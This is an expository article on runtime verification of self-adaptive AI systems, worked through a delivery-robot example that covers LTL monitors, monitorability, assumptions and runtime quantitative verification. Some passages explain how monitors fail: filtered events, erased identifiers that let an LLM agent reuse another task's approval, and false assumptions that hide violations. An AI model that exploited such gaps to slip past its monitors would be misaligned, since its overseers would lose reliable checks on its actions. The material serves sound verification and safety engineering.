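# Runtime verification as a way of explaining the behaviour of self-adaptive AI systems

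## Self-adaptive AI systems, runtime monitors and explanations

A self-adaptive AI system changes its own behaviour or configuration while it runs, and learned components make or inform some of those changes. A cloud service that adds servers when demand rises can be such a system, as can a robot that switches to a locating method that uses less power when its battery runs low. Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal specification, which states exactly what property the run should have. A program called a monitor reads the record of the run and outputs a verdict that the run satisfies the specification, violates it, or is still inconclusive. Some newer monitors also show which events led to the verdict, and by what steps. People who operate, repair or certify adaptive systems want to know why those systems behaved as they did. These newer monitors offer them a rigorous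 kind of explanation, though it directly explains the verdict rather than the system's behaviour.

### The adaptation loop

Engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work that users care about, and the managing system monitors it and changes it when necessary. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) gives the example of a cloud service. The service is the managed system, and the module that adjusts its computing resources to the workload is part of the managing system.

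Many managing systems follow the MAPE-K cycle, named after its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) and the knowledge they share. Kephart and Chess described it in 2003, and *ROSA* (2025), a framework for self-adaptive robots, still follows it. In the monitoring step, the managing system collects data about the managed system and its surroundings and updates the shared knowledge. The analysis step uses that knowledge to decide whether adaptation is needed and, if so, evaluates the alternative configurations. The planning step picks one of them based on the system's goals and works out how to reach it from the current configuration. The execution step carries out the plan, and the monitoring step then detects its effects. The steps need not be separate programs. Gheibi and colleagues point out that a system may merge analysis and planning into a single decision-making component.

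*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) adopts MAPLE-K, a version of the MAPE-K loop with an added "legitimate" step between planning and execution, which checks that the proposed plan is safe.

Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning*, applied the loop in simulation to a small mobile robot that has to pick up and deliver materials at several places in a building, as fast as it can and on a limited battery. Probes in its software report its location and charge once a second. One analysis component checks whether the mission is still on track. Another, the Energy Predictor, uses a learned model of power consumption to predict whether the remaining charge will take the robot as far as the charging station in its current plan. If it won't, the planner computes a new route and configuration, and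 the execution step cancels the robot's current instructions and sends new ones. The planner can trade speed against energy when it chooses the new plan. In the paper's example, one leg of the journey drains 357 milliwatt-hours at half speed and 628 at full speed.

A learned component, whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules, can enter the loop by forecasting something that the analysis step needs, as the Energy Predictor does. Supporting analysis was the most common use of learning in the older literature. Of the 109 studies that Gheibi and colleagues reviewed, none later than 2019, 83 used learning to support analysis, 57 planning, 23 monitoring and one execution, with many studies counted under more than one step.

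Learned components can also choose the adaptation. *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes a design by Nascimento and Lucena in which a neural network replaces analysis and planning, taking in sensor readings and producing output that directs the agent's actions. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a large language model generates the plans as lists of rules that limit which actions the system may take. The managed system, which performs the task that the loop controls, can contain learned components too. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) counts deep-learning components inside the robot as a source of uncertainty, along with the unpredictable surroundings. A network that recognises obstacles would be an example. The managing system then has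 to adapt a component whose responses nobody has fully specified.

### A delivery robot with two rules

Consider a simpler robot of the same sort as the one that Jamshidi and colleagues studied. It carries parcels on request. A learned battery predictor estimates how much charge a route will use, and a learned planner decides what the robot does next. Its operators have set two rules:

- **Rule A:** whenever the battery is low, the robot is charging at the next step.
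- **Rule B:** the robot eventually delivers every request.

One run of the robot lasts six steps and leaves the following trace, the time-ordered record of what a monitor can observe.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | request | nothing | battery low | nothing | delivery | charging |

The robot broke Rule A. Its battery was low at step 2, so it should have been charging at step 3, but it did not charge until step 5. If the run ends at step 5, the robot kept Rule B, because the only request led to a delivery at step 4. Rule B sets no deadline, so the robot could have kept both rules by charging first and delivering afterwards. The trace does not record the predictor's estimates or the options the planner compared, so it does not show why the robot delivered first.

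### Why checks before deployment are not enough

Before the robot goes into service, its builders can test it by running it in a finite number of chosen situations. They can also use model checking, in which a program examines every behaviour that a formal model of the system allows. If some behaviour violates the property, the model checker outputs it as a counterexample, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) explains.

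A proof about a model holds for the real system only as far as the model fits it. In an early article for *ERCIM News*, Leucker (Technical University of Munich) observed that even a verified program may fail in operation because of a compiler bug, or because timing and memory behave differently from what the verifiers expected. He thought it "next to impossible" to analyse highly adaptive systems in advance, or applications that assemble themselves from other parties' services at runtime. Learned components make the model fit the system less well. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) names two basic difficulties for formal methods, opaque neural controllers and distribution shift, where the data a component receives in use differ from its training data.

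Robots also wear out, and their sensors lose accuracy or draw more power. Jamshidi and colleagues note that an adaptation can only be as good as the estimates behind it. If a new configuration needs more energy than the model predicts, the robot may switch to it to save the mission and then run out of battery. The builders also cannot list every configuration, because the number grows exponentially with the number of options and can reach millions or billions.

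Testing uses the real software, but the tester has to think of the situations and build them. The evaluation of the mobile robot illustrates how hard this can be. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independent of the designers, ran more than 280 sets of tests, of which only 120 were valid. The battery tests were the worst, because a severe drain stopped any robot, while a mild one let even the baseline robot, which headed for the nearest charger at a fixed threshold, finish its mission. The obstacle tests went better. The adaptive robot completed fewer tasks than the baseline in about 9 per cent of them, and more but not all of the tasks in about 18 per cent. These are decent results for the method, but a user still cannot tell from them which group the next mission will fall into.

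Simulators may also leave out conditions that matter in the field, such as a change in the weather, a problem that Sartaj and colleagues call the reality gap. A robot's AI components need retraining as its environment changes, and after each retraining the existing test results are for an earlier version.

### What runtime verification checks instead

Runtime verification examines an execution as it takes place. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) formally describes the task as checking whether w is an element of L(φ), where w is the current execution and L(φ) is the set of executions that the property φ permits. Model checking has the larger task of establishing that every execution of the model is an element of L(φ). Like testing, runtime verification relies on concrete executions, but it uses the requests, obstacles and battery faults that occur during operation instead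 of constructing inputs and applying them to the system.

Runtime verification also does not need a model of the system, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) stress. A monitor can check a planner that nobody understands, provided that the monitor receives the relevant events. This makes the method attractive for learned components. Ferrando proposes treating language models inside autonomous systems as opaque parts whose observable behaviour a monitor supervises while their internal reasoning remains unverified.

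However, the verdict covers only one execution, so a robot that kept Rule B today may still break it tomorrow. While the system is running, the monitor also has only the beginning of that execution to check. A finite trace can be enough to establish a violation of Rule A, because once step 3 has passed without charging, nothing later can undo the violation. No finite trace can settle Rule B while the robot is in service, because a late parcel may still arrive and a new request may still fail. The verdict on Rule B stays inconclusive until someone declares the run finished.

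The methods work well together. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working-group report on the field, describes runtime verification as a possible complement to model checking, and Leucker gives a specific way to divide the work between them. Proofs about part of a system often rest on assumptions about its environment, and a monitor can check those assumptions during operation. A proof that the delivery robot always reaches its charger might assume that crossing a corridor never uses more than a certain amount of charge. A monitor could raise an alarm the first time a crossing used more.

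*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* uses "run-time verification" in a different sense from the delivery example, where a monitor checks the trace of what happened. Before each episode, the managing system builds a new model from the parameters it has observed, and a model checker tests the candidate plan on it. This check happens during operation, but it is run on a model of what may happen next.

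### What counts as an explanation of behaviour

Researchers use the word "explanation" loosely, and a list of influential inputs often passes for one. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, drew a stricter definition from their review of the literature. An explanation of behaviour has three ingredients:

- the important features that led to the behaviour
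- at least one reason for it
- the steps that shaped it

They describe the pattern as grounds, then cause, then effects, and hold that these elements always go together. "Because of B, C and D" is incomplete unless it is linked to A, the behaviour it is meant to explain. Their wording is slightly inconsistent, since they refer to steps that shape the behaviour in the definition and to effects, meaning the behaviour that follows, in the commentary. Under both versions, the explanation has to connect the circumstances to the behaviour.

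Under this definition, Beyer and colleagues exclude LIME and SHAP, two popular techniques that score how much each input contributed to a model's output, because a ranking of features is not yet an explanation. They treat heatmaps over medical images the same way, because a heatmap marks the pixels that mattered but leaves the doctor to supply the causal link to the diagnosis. They also warn that methods that learn from data typically capture correlations, which need not be causal.

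For the delivery robot, an explanation that meets the definition might be as follows. The battery was low, the customer was near and the charger was farther away (features). The predictor estimated that the charge would cover both trips, and the planner prioritised finishing a delivery whenever the estimate allowed it (reason). So the robot kept to its route at step 3, delivered at step 4 and charged at step 5 (steps). The low battery, the delivery and the charging come from the trace, but the distances, the route at step 3 and the entire reason are invented for this example.

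On the same account, self-explanation is a system's ability to generate and output such explanations at runtime. "At runtime" here includes explanations given shortly after the action and forensic ones that follow a long analysis of a failure. The explaining component may also be added from outside, in which case it becomes part of the extended system. A monitor could therefore be the explaining component if it could provide the right content.

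*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The same sentence could qualify for a maintenance engineer and be useless to a customer. An account that gives features, reason and steps may still baffle its reader, so it can meet the definition based on those three ingredients without meeting this one. A neat but false story may also satisfy a reader, and Leue and colleagues therefore propose making correctness part of the definition. The three ingredients are the better test of what a monitor's output contains, but only studies with people can show whether it helps anybody.

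### Compliance, verdict and action

Three questions about the robot's run are easy to confuse.

**Did the system comply?** The verdict answers this. The robot violated Rule A.

The monitor returned that verdict because the battery was low at step 2 of the trace and the robot was not charging at step 3, which Rule A forbids.

**Why did the system act as it did?** To explain why the robot carried on with its delivery, we need to look at the predictor, the planner and the circumstances they were responding to.

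A good explanation of a monitor's verdict can sound like an explanation of the system's action. "Because it was not charging at step 3" fully explains the verdict, but it only restates what the robot did without explaining why. This gap follows from how the basic kind of monitor works. As *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes, such a monitor has no knowledge of the system, so its verdict can depend only on the part of the run it has observed.

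Three robots can leave the same six-step trace for different reasons. In the first, the battery predictor underestimated how much charge the route would use. In the second, the prediction was accurate, but training had led the planner to prioritise deliveries over a full battery. The third set off for the charger at once and found another robot occupying it. The monitor returns the same verdict and justification for all three, but each needs a different remedy. The operators should retrain the first robot's predictor and the second's planner, and buy a second charger for the third. The question about action also arises when a robot breaks no rule, for example when it delivers on time by a strangely long route.

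Leucker's architecture for safety-critical systems separates detecting a fault from identifying what failed. For example, a monitor may find that a client program does not follow a communication protocol, and the cause may be that the client uses an old version of it. A separate diagnosis layer combines the verdicts of several monitors with general information about the system to infer a smallest set of faulty components that would account for those verdicts. This provides much more than a single verdict, but it depends on information that no trace contains. It also looks for faulty components, and a learned planner that puts deliveries first because its training rewarded them may not have any.

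## From observed events to a verdict

### What reaches the monitor

Engineers make several choices before a monitor has a trace to read. They first instrument the robot by adding code that emits an event when something relevant happens. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, divides the remaining steps into two operations. Projection selects the parts of an event that a given monitor may receive, and abstraction translates them into the monitor's input vocabulary. Either operation can discard the event. For example, a battery reading might contain the charge, a timestamp, a cell temperature and a serial number. Projection keeps only the charge, 19 per cent, and abstraction translates it into "battery low" because the charge has just dropped below the chosen threshold of 20 per cent.

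Together these operations form the observation function, the mapping from what happens in the system to what the monitor receives. *Runtime Verification* uses a very simple one. Each step of an execution is the set σ of basic statements true at that step, and the monitor receives σ ∩ P, where P is the set of statements it can observe. If P does not contain "another robot is at the charger", the monitor's input is the same whether the charger is free or occupied.

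In this notation, the delivery robot's trace is {request}, {}, {low}, {}, {delivery}, {charging}. A monitor can process it online, one step at a time, or offline from a log. The verdicts can be the same, but an offline verdict comes too late to prevent anything in the run.

### The two rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators for order in time. A basic statement such as "low" is true at a step if it belongs to that step's set. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, build the logic from "next" and "until" and derive the other operators from them:

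- "next φ" holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- "φ until ψ" holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k, with k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to k − 1.
- "eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", so φ holds now or at some later step.
- "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ", so φ holds now and at every later step.

The robot's rules then become:

- **Rule A:** always (low → next charging)
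- **Rule B:** always (request → eventually delivery)

The formula for Rule B is weaker than the English sentence. If two customers each request a parcel and the robot then makes one delivery, the formula holds, because a delivery follows each request. The formula cannot express which parcel the robot delivered.

### Three possible verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite prefix of one. The usual solution is a three-valued semantics, which Bauer and colleagues introduced and Amjad and colleagues analyse. For a prefix u and a formula φ, the verdict is:

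- **satisfied** if every infinite continuation of u makes φ true
- **violated** if every infinite continuation of u makes φ false
- **inconclusive** otherwise

"Every continuation" means every sequence of events, including ones that no real robot could produce, because the monitor has no model to rule them out. Later events cannot overturn a verdict of satisfied or violated, because any continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one.

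Formula progression is one way to compute these verdicts. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The verdict is "violated" if the new formula simplifies to "false" and "satisfied" if it simplifies to "true". In the table below, A and B stand for the complete formulas.

| Step | Event | Still required for Rule A | Verdict on A | Still required for Rule B | Verdict on B |
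|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | A | inconclusive | eventually delivery, and B | inconclusive |
| 1 | nothing | A | inconclusive | eventually delivery, and B | inconclusive |
| 2 | battery low | charging, and A | inconclusive | eventually delivery, and B | inconclusive |
| 3 | nothing | false | violated | eventually delivery, and B | inconclusive |
| 4 | delivery | false | violated | B | inconclusive |
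| 5 | charging | false | violated | B | inconclusive |

The low battery at step 2 adds the requirement that the robot be charging at the next step. Step 3 does not meet it.

Progression depends on good simplification. For example, the formula "eventually a, or eventually not a" is true of every trace, so the right verdict is "satisfied" before any event has arrived. But each half is inconclusive on its own, so a monitor that evaluated the halves separately and combined their verdicts would miss this. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided that the simplifier can catch such cases.

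The other common method does this work before the run. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes building one automaton for the formula and another for its negation, then combining them into a finite-state machine that outputs one of the three verdicts. The machine makes only one transition per event, but its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

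The verdict on Rule B is the same at step 3, when a customer is still waiting, as at step 4, when nobody is. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) uses a finer scale of four truth values, which can separate the two steps because they also record whether the trace so far would satisfy the formula if the run ended now. On that scale, Rule B is temporarily false from step 0 to step 3 and temporarily true from step 4.

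LTLf is the version of LTL for finished traces, where "eventually" means at or before the last step. If the robot's run ends at step 5, its trace satisfies Rule B under LTLf. Amjad and colleagues argue against using such a logic for a system that is still running, because the monitor would treat an unfinished run as complete. LTLf is the natural choice for the log of a shift that has ended.

### Which rules a monitor can decide

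Rule B stays inconclusive however long the robot runs, because any finite prefix can continue with endless requests and no delivery, or with nothing but deliveries. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for a property of this form. This holds for permanent verdicts, but an operator may still want to know that a request is open.

Under the most common definition, a property is monitorable if every finite prefix has some finite extension that yields a verdict of satisfied or violated. A prefix with no such extension is called "ugly", and for Rule B, every prefix is ugly. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that an inconclusive prefix need not be ugly. Suppose the rule is "travelling until docked" and the robot has travelled for three steps. The verdict is inconclusive, but docking at the next step would satisfy the rule,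 and stopping without docking would violate it.

Rule A is monitorable because, after any prefix, a low battery followed by a step without charging would violate it. However, its monitor can never output "satisfied", since the robot could still break the rule later. Rule A is a safety property, meaning that a finite prefix is enough to establish any violation. In a co-safety property, a finite prefix is enough to establish satisfaction. An example is "the robot eventually makes a delivery", which one delivery satisfies permanently and no finite prefix can violate. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some formulas that are neither, such as "eventually p, or always r".

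Researchers disagree about which properties count as monitorable. A weaker definition requires only that at least one prefix lead to a permanent verdict. The rule "the robot charges at step 1, or it makes deliveries again and again for ever" meets this definition. Charging at step 1 satisfies the rule immediately, but if the robot does anything else at that step, no later event can produce a verdict. Amjad and colleagues class properties of this form as weakly monitorable, while *Runtime Verification*, which uses the stronger definition, lists the same form as not monitorable. Even the stronger definition guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, and if a robot always obeys Rule A, its monitor never reaches one.

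### Deadlines, parcel numbers and margins

Adding a deadline to Rule B, as in "always (request → delivery within five steps)", lets a monitor detect violations. If five steps pass after a request without a delivery, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. The delivery at step 4 meets this deadline, but with a three-step limit the verdict would have been "violated" at step 3. The deadline also changes what the rule requires, because a robot that delivers after six steps satisfies the original Rule B but violates the new version.

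Counting steps works only if steps have a fixed length. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches intervals of real time to the operators. The monitor then needs a clock as well as events, because a robot can miss a deadline while no event occurs. In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) therefore compute each verdict from the observations and the current time. Their running example requires an event *a* within 10 time units of the start and no event *b* in the first 20. For the robot, *a* could be docking at the charger and *b* a low-battery event, with time in minutes. The rule is violated as soon as the battery is low at or before minute 20, or once minute 10 has passed without a docking. It can be satisfied only after minute 20, because a low battery could still violate it until then.

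Data parameters handle the case of the two customers and the single delivery. Each event carries a parcel number p, and the rule becomes "for every p, always (request(p) → delivery(p) within five steps)". Conceptually, the monitoring system runs one copy of the monitor for each parcel and sends each event to the copy with the matching number. A delivery of parcel 7 then no longer counts towards the request for parcel 8. Memory use grows with the number of open requests.

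Signal temporal logic (STL) works with numerical signals such as charge or speed, and its monitors can output a number, the robustness value, in addition to a verdict. For a comparison "x ≥ c", this value is x − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and "always" take the minimum, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

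Suppose the robot's charge at steps 0 to 5 was 31, 25, 19, 16, 12 and 15 per cent, and the rule is "always (charge ≥ 10)". The differences between the charge and the limit are 21, 15, 9, 6, 2 and 5. The rule's value is their minimum, 2, so the robot kept the rule by two percentage points, and the verdict would be the same if every reading were wrong by less than that. If the limit were 15 per cent, the value would be −3. While a run continues, the value of an "always" rule is only an upper bound, because a later reading can lower the minimum but never raise it. If a formula combines a margin in percentage points with a margin in metres, their minimum means little until someone has decided how to scale them.

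### When the observations are enough

Each of these monitors can only be as good as its input. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when that input is sufficient. Let b(τ) be the correct answer to some question after the prefix τ, for example whether the robot has violated Rule A yet. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives, and let H be the set of prefixes that can occur in the deployment. The observation function is sufficient for the question if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

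obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor for the question can exist if and only if every two runs that give the monitor the same input have the same answer.

For the proof, suppose first that an exact monitor exists, so that some function g satisfies g(obs(τ)) = b(τ) for every τ in H. If two prefixes give the same input, g returns the same answer for both. Since g is always right, their correct answers are also the same, so the condition holds. Now suppose instead that the condition holds. For each input w that can occur, we can choose any prefix τ in H with obs(τ) = w and define g(w) as b(τ). Every choice gives the same value, because all prefixes with that input have the same correct answer, so g is right for every τ in H. The proof shows that a correct function exists but gives no method for computing it.

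Filtering can easily break the condition. Suppose that the engineers save bandwidth by dropping every step at which nothing happens, and consider two runs:

| Run | What happened | What the monitor receives | Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | battery low, nothing, charging | battery low, charging | violated |
| 2 | battery low, charging | battery low, charging | not violated |

No monitor that receives only the filtered events can give the correct verdict for both runs, whatever its algorithm. The fault is easy to miss in testing. After filtering, the delivery robot's six-step trace becomes request, battery low, delivery, charging, and a monitor still finds a violation because delivery, rather than charging, follows the low battery. Ferrando describes the same effect in a rule that requires an approval within the last six observations. If the filter discards diagnostic events, an old approval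 appears more recent than it is.

Removing identifiers can cause similar problems. In one test of Ferrando's AgenticRV software, which monitors agents built on language models, erasing the task identifier let an agent send a report using an approval given for a different task.

Sufficiency depends on the question. The filter that removes information needed to check Rule A is harmless for Rule B on a finished trace, because Rule B concerns only the order of requests and deliveries, which the filter preserves. The proof does not require b to be about compliance, so the condition also applies to questions about why the robot acted. A monitor that controls whether an action may go ahead can refuse every ambiguous case for safety, but this will block some harmless actions and will not recover the missing information.

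The condition also depends on H. If the robot always did something observable in the step after a low battery, run 1 could not occur, and the filter would be sufficient for Rule A. But that assumption about the robot is false, as step 3 of its trace shows.

### Deciding earlier with assumptions

Assumption-based runtime verification makes such assumptions explicit. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta give the monitor a model K of how the system may behave, which can be a detailed design model or a single constraint. The monitor considers only the runs of K that are compatible with its observations. The verdict is "satisfied under the assumption" if all of these runs satisfy the formula, "violated under the assumption" if all of them violate it, and "unknown" if some satisfy it and others violate it. If no run of K fits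 the observations, the verdict is "out-of-model".

An assumption can even make Rule B decidable. Suppose the robot emits a shutdown event at the end of its shift, and assume that no request or delivery ever follows it. When the event arrives, the monitor can output "satisfied" if no request is open and "violated" if one is. In LTLf, declaring the run finished allows a final verdict in the same way.

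Assumptions can also let a monitor reach a verdict sooner. The earlier timed rule requires the robot to dock within 10 minutes and have no low battery for 20. Cimatti and colleagues add an assumption that, applied to the robot, means its battery is never low in the first minute or within 10 minutes after docking. If the robot docks at minutes 4 and 12 and its battery has not been low by then, the monitor can output "satisfied" at minute 12. Without the assumption, it would have to wait until minute 20 had passed.

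Suppose that the assumption is false and the battery is low at minute 18. The robot has broken the rule, so the monitor's "satisfied" verdict from six minutes earlier was wrong. The verdict changes to "out-of-model" rather than "violated", because no run that fits the assumption has a low battery six minutes after docking. If the battery is low at minute 21 instead, the verdict is also "out-of-model", even though the robot kept the rule. Verdicts are therefore permanent only while the observations fit the assumption. Once they don't, the operator has to withdraw any earlier verdict and evaluate the rule again without the assumption, or with a better one.

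A false assumption can also hide a violation. The *NuRV 2.0.0 User Manual* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2022), which documents a tool for this method, uses the example of the formula "p until q" with the assumption that exactly one of p and q is true at each step. If neither is true at the first step, an ordinary monitor outputs "violated". A monitor that uses the assumption outputs "out-of-model" instead, because the assumption rules that step out, and an alarm set only for violations will not go off.

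The method is particularly useful when readings are imprecise or missing. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) handle such readings by treating the rule as a symbolic formula and solving it as observations arrive. If a reading puts the robot's charge between 18 and 22 per cent, a monitor cannot determine from that reading alone whether the charge is below 20. But if the previous reading was exactly 23 and the charge never falls by more than two points in a step, the charge must be at least 21.

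With the docking assumption, the monitor needs no battery data. If the robot docks at minutes 0, 7 and 16, the assumption rules out a low battery throughout the first 20 minutes, so the monitor returns "satisfied" at minute 16. This is also the most dangerous case, because if the battery does run low after a docking, nothing in the trace contradicts the assumption. The wrong verdict then stands, and the monitor never returns "out-of-model".

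A permanent verdict also has a practical drawback. After step 3, the monitor for Rule A outputs "violated" for the rest of the run, even if the robot has since adapted and no longer breaks the rule. Cimatti and colleagues therefore let operators reset the monitor, so that it evaluates the rule from the current step onwards but keeps what it has inferred from earlier events. In their example, the rule is that p never occurs and the assumption is that it occurs at most once. If p has occurred and the operator then resets the monitor, the verdict is "satisfied", because the assumption rules out a second occurrence. A monitor restarted with an empty memory could not reach this verdict, because it would have no record of the first occurrence.

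Engineers can take their assumptions from design models or from data collected in operation. In a self-adaptive system, both sources can go out of date because each adaptation changes the behaviour they describe. A robot that switches to a sensor that uses more power may run low on battery within 10 minutes of docking, which it never did before. Engineers can write a separate assumption for each configuration, or one loose enough to cover them all. A looser assumption is safer, but it excludes fewer runs, so some verdicts will come later or not at all.

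## Checking adaptation decisions and learned components

Adaptation can make a monitor's rule out of date, as well as its assumptions. Operators may shorten a delivery deadline while the robot is carrying a parcel, or a hospital may attach another sensor to a patient whose condition is getting worse. The simplest response is to replace the monitor with one that checks the new rule, but this loses the record of the run so far.

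### Requirements that change during the run

Suppose the delivery robot's operators cut its deadline from five steps to three at step 2. A monitor started afresh at that point never receives the request from step 0, so it reports nothing when the robot delivers a step late. A monitor that kept the open request would output "violated" at step 3.

*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to replace a rule without losing this information. Its example is a body sensor network, where a central unit, the BodyHub, collects a patient's vital signs. One requirement is that whenever the BodyHub requests data during a cycle, the thermometer replies within two seconds and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that.

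An engineer writes the requirement in a restricted form of English. Software translates it into MTL and into an observer, a small finite-state machine with an error state. This observer also has states for "no cycle running", "cycle running, no reply due", "waiting for the thermometer" and "waiting for the pulse sensor". If a reply is late, a timer moves the observer to the error state. The observer's structure represents the requirement, and its current state records how far the run has got. The method edits the structure and keeps the current state.

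Carwehl and colleagues define five edits to a rule. An operator can change a time limit, swap one event for another, add a reply to the end of the chain, remove a reply, or split the chain so that the order of replies no longer matters. If the operator removes the thermometer from the rule while the observer is waiting for it, the observer's current state disappears, so the edit moves the observer on to waiting for the pulse sensor. The managing system puts each edit in the same queue as the events, so the observer processes earlier events under the old rule and later ones under the new rule. A person still decides which requirement has changed and how.

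The team tested the method on an Arduino Mega, a microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of working memory. Processing an event took 0.13 milliseconds on average, and the observers for real properties needed 355 to 1,136 bytes each. The observers classified all 180 test traces correctly, 20 for each of nine properties. Editing an observer took 1.01 milliseconds, while replacing it took 5.11. This difference hardly matters when deadlines are measured in seconds. The more important benefit of editing is that it preserves the observer's state, because a restarted observer has to wait for the next cycle and leaves the current one unchecked.

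However, the 180 traces tested only rules that stayed the same. Carwehl and colleagues had no ground truth for a rule that changes during a run, so they demonstrated five successive changes to one requirement but could not check whether the verdicts were right. Three of the five changes work only for chains of replies.

The right verdict is not obvious when a rule changes during a run. If the operators shorten the robot's deadline to three steps just before the delivery at step 4, the robot immediately violates a rule it can no longer keep. The method allows this, and operators may or may not want to count it as a failure. Either way, an explanation of the verdict has to include the change and when it happened, because someone reading a log with only the verdict and the final rule would think the three-step deadline had applied from the start.

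### Choosing a configuration from an updated model

A managing system also needs to estimate what each available configuration would do next. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) proposes repeating this estimate whenever the environment changes, for example when an outside service starts to fail more often.

A Markov chain represents the system and its environment as a set of states, with a probability for each move between them that depends only on the current state. Observations update the probabilities. A model checker then recomputes measures such as the probability of failure or the expected cost, and the managing system picks a configuration that meets the requirements.

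The delivery robot is a small example, with invented figures. It can reach a customer through a corridor or by a longer outer route. An obstacle blocks the corridor with probability p, forcing the robot to take a detour that may drain its battery.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | customer | 1 − p |
| start | detour | p |
| detour | customer | 0.8 |
| detour | stranded | 0.2 |

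In the corridor, the robot can become stranded only if it takes the detour, so the probability of stranding is p × 0.2. On the outer route, the probability is always 0.03. The operators require a probability of at most 0.05, written in probabilistic temporal logic as P≤0.05 [eventually stranded]. If both routes meet the requirement, the robot takes the one with the lower expected energy use. The corridor needs 300 milliwatt-hours when it is clear and 700 with the detour, and the outer route needs 500.

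The engineers' initial estimate of p is treated as if it came from 20 crossings, 2 of them blocked, so p = 2/20 = 0.1. The robot then finds the corridor blocked on 7 of its next 10 crossings. Bayesian updating, which combines the earlier estimate with the new observations, gives p = (2 + 7)/(20 + 10) = 0.3.

| | Corridor: stranded | Corridor: energy | Outer route: stranded | Outer route: energy | Choice |
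|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.02 | 340 | 0.03 | 500 | corridor |
| p = 0.3 | 0.06 | 420 | 0.03 | 500 | outer route |

The corridor is still cheaper on average, but it no longer meets the requirement. The choice changes as soon as p exceeds 0.25.

Because the requirement concerns a probability, the system can change the robot's route even if the robot has reached its customer on all ten trips. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues call a violation "predicted" when the observation that reveals it comes from operations that the requirement does not cover. Their example is a medical system with a limit on how often an alarm fails after an analysis of the patient's data. If the alarm fails after an analysis, the system detects a violation. If it fails after the patient has pressed the button, the system predicts one, because the estimated failure rate of the alarm service has risen.

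Running a full model checker after every observation can be slow. For the medical system, the engineers can derive a formula once, before operation:

P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

Here y is the failure rate of the analysis service, x is that of the alarm service, and 0.12 is the probability that a completed analysis leads to an alarm. At runtime the system only has to insert new values of x and y. Another technique reduced verification time by up to two orders of magnitude by reusing results for unchanged parts of the model.

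*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* promises "irrefutable proof" that the reconfigured software meets its requirements, but the proof holds only for the model. Suppose builders start work in the corridor and block it 70 per cent of the time. The estimate of 0.3 is then far too low, because it still includes the older crossings, and the true probability of becoming stranded is 0.14. Giving less weight to old observations would make the estimate respond faster but also fluctuate more. After the switch, the robot avoids the corridor and so collects no more data about it. The estimate will stay at 0.3 after the builders have left unless the robot occasionally tries the corridor or learns from another source that they have gone.

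These figures have an advantage over a verdict on a trace in explaining an adaptation, because the managing system used them to make its choice. For example, the robot changed its route because the estimated probability of becoming stranded had risen from 0.02 to 0.06, above the limit of 0.05. That explanation can be true even if the estimate was wrong.

### An assurance case that changes with the system

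In many safety-critical industries, developers have to supply an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A self-adaptive system complicates this because it chooses some of its configurations after the developers have finished the argument.

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, address this with a method called ENTRUST. It has five stages before operation and two automated ones during it. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that measures properties of the sea, such as salinity, with several sensors. It can change its speed and switch sensors on or off, and it has four requirements:

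- **R1:** at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled
- **R2:** at most 120 joules of sensor energy for every 10 metres
- **R3:** among the configurations that meet R1 and R2, the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and slowness
- **R4:** a speed of zero if the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate

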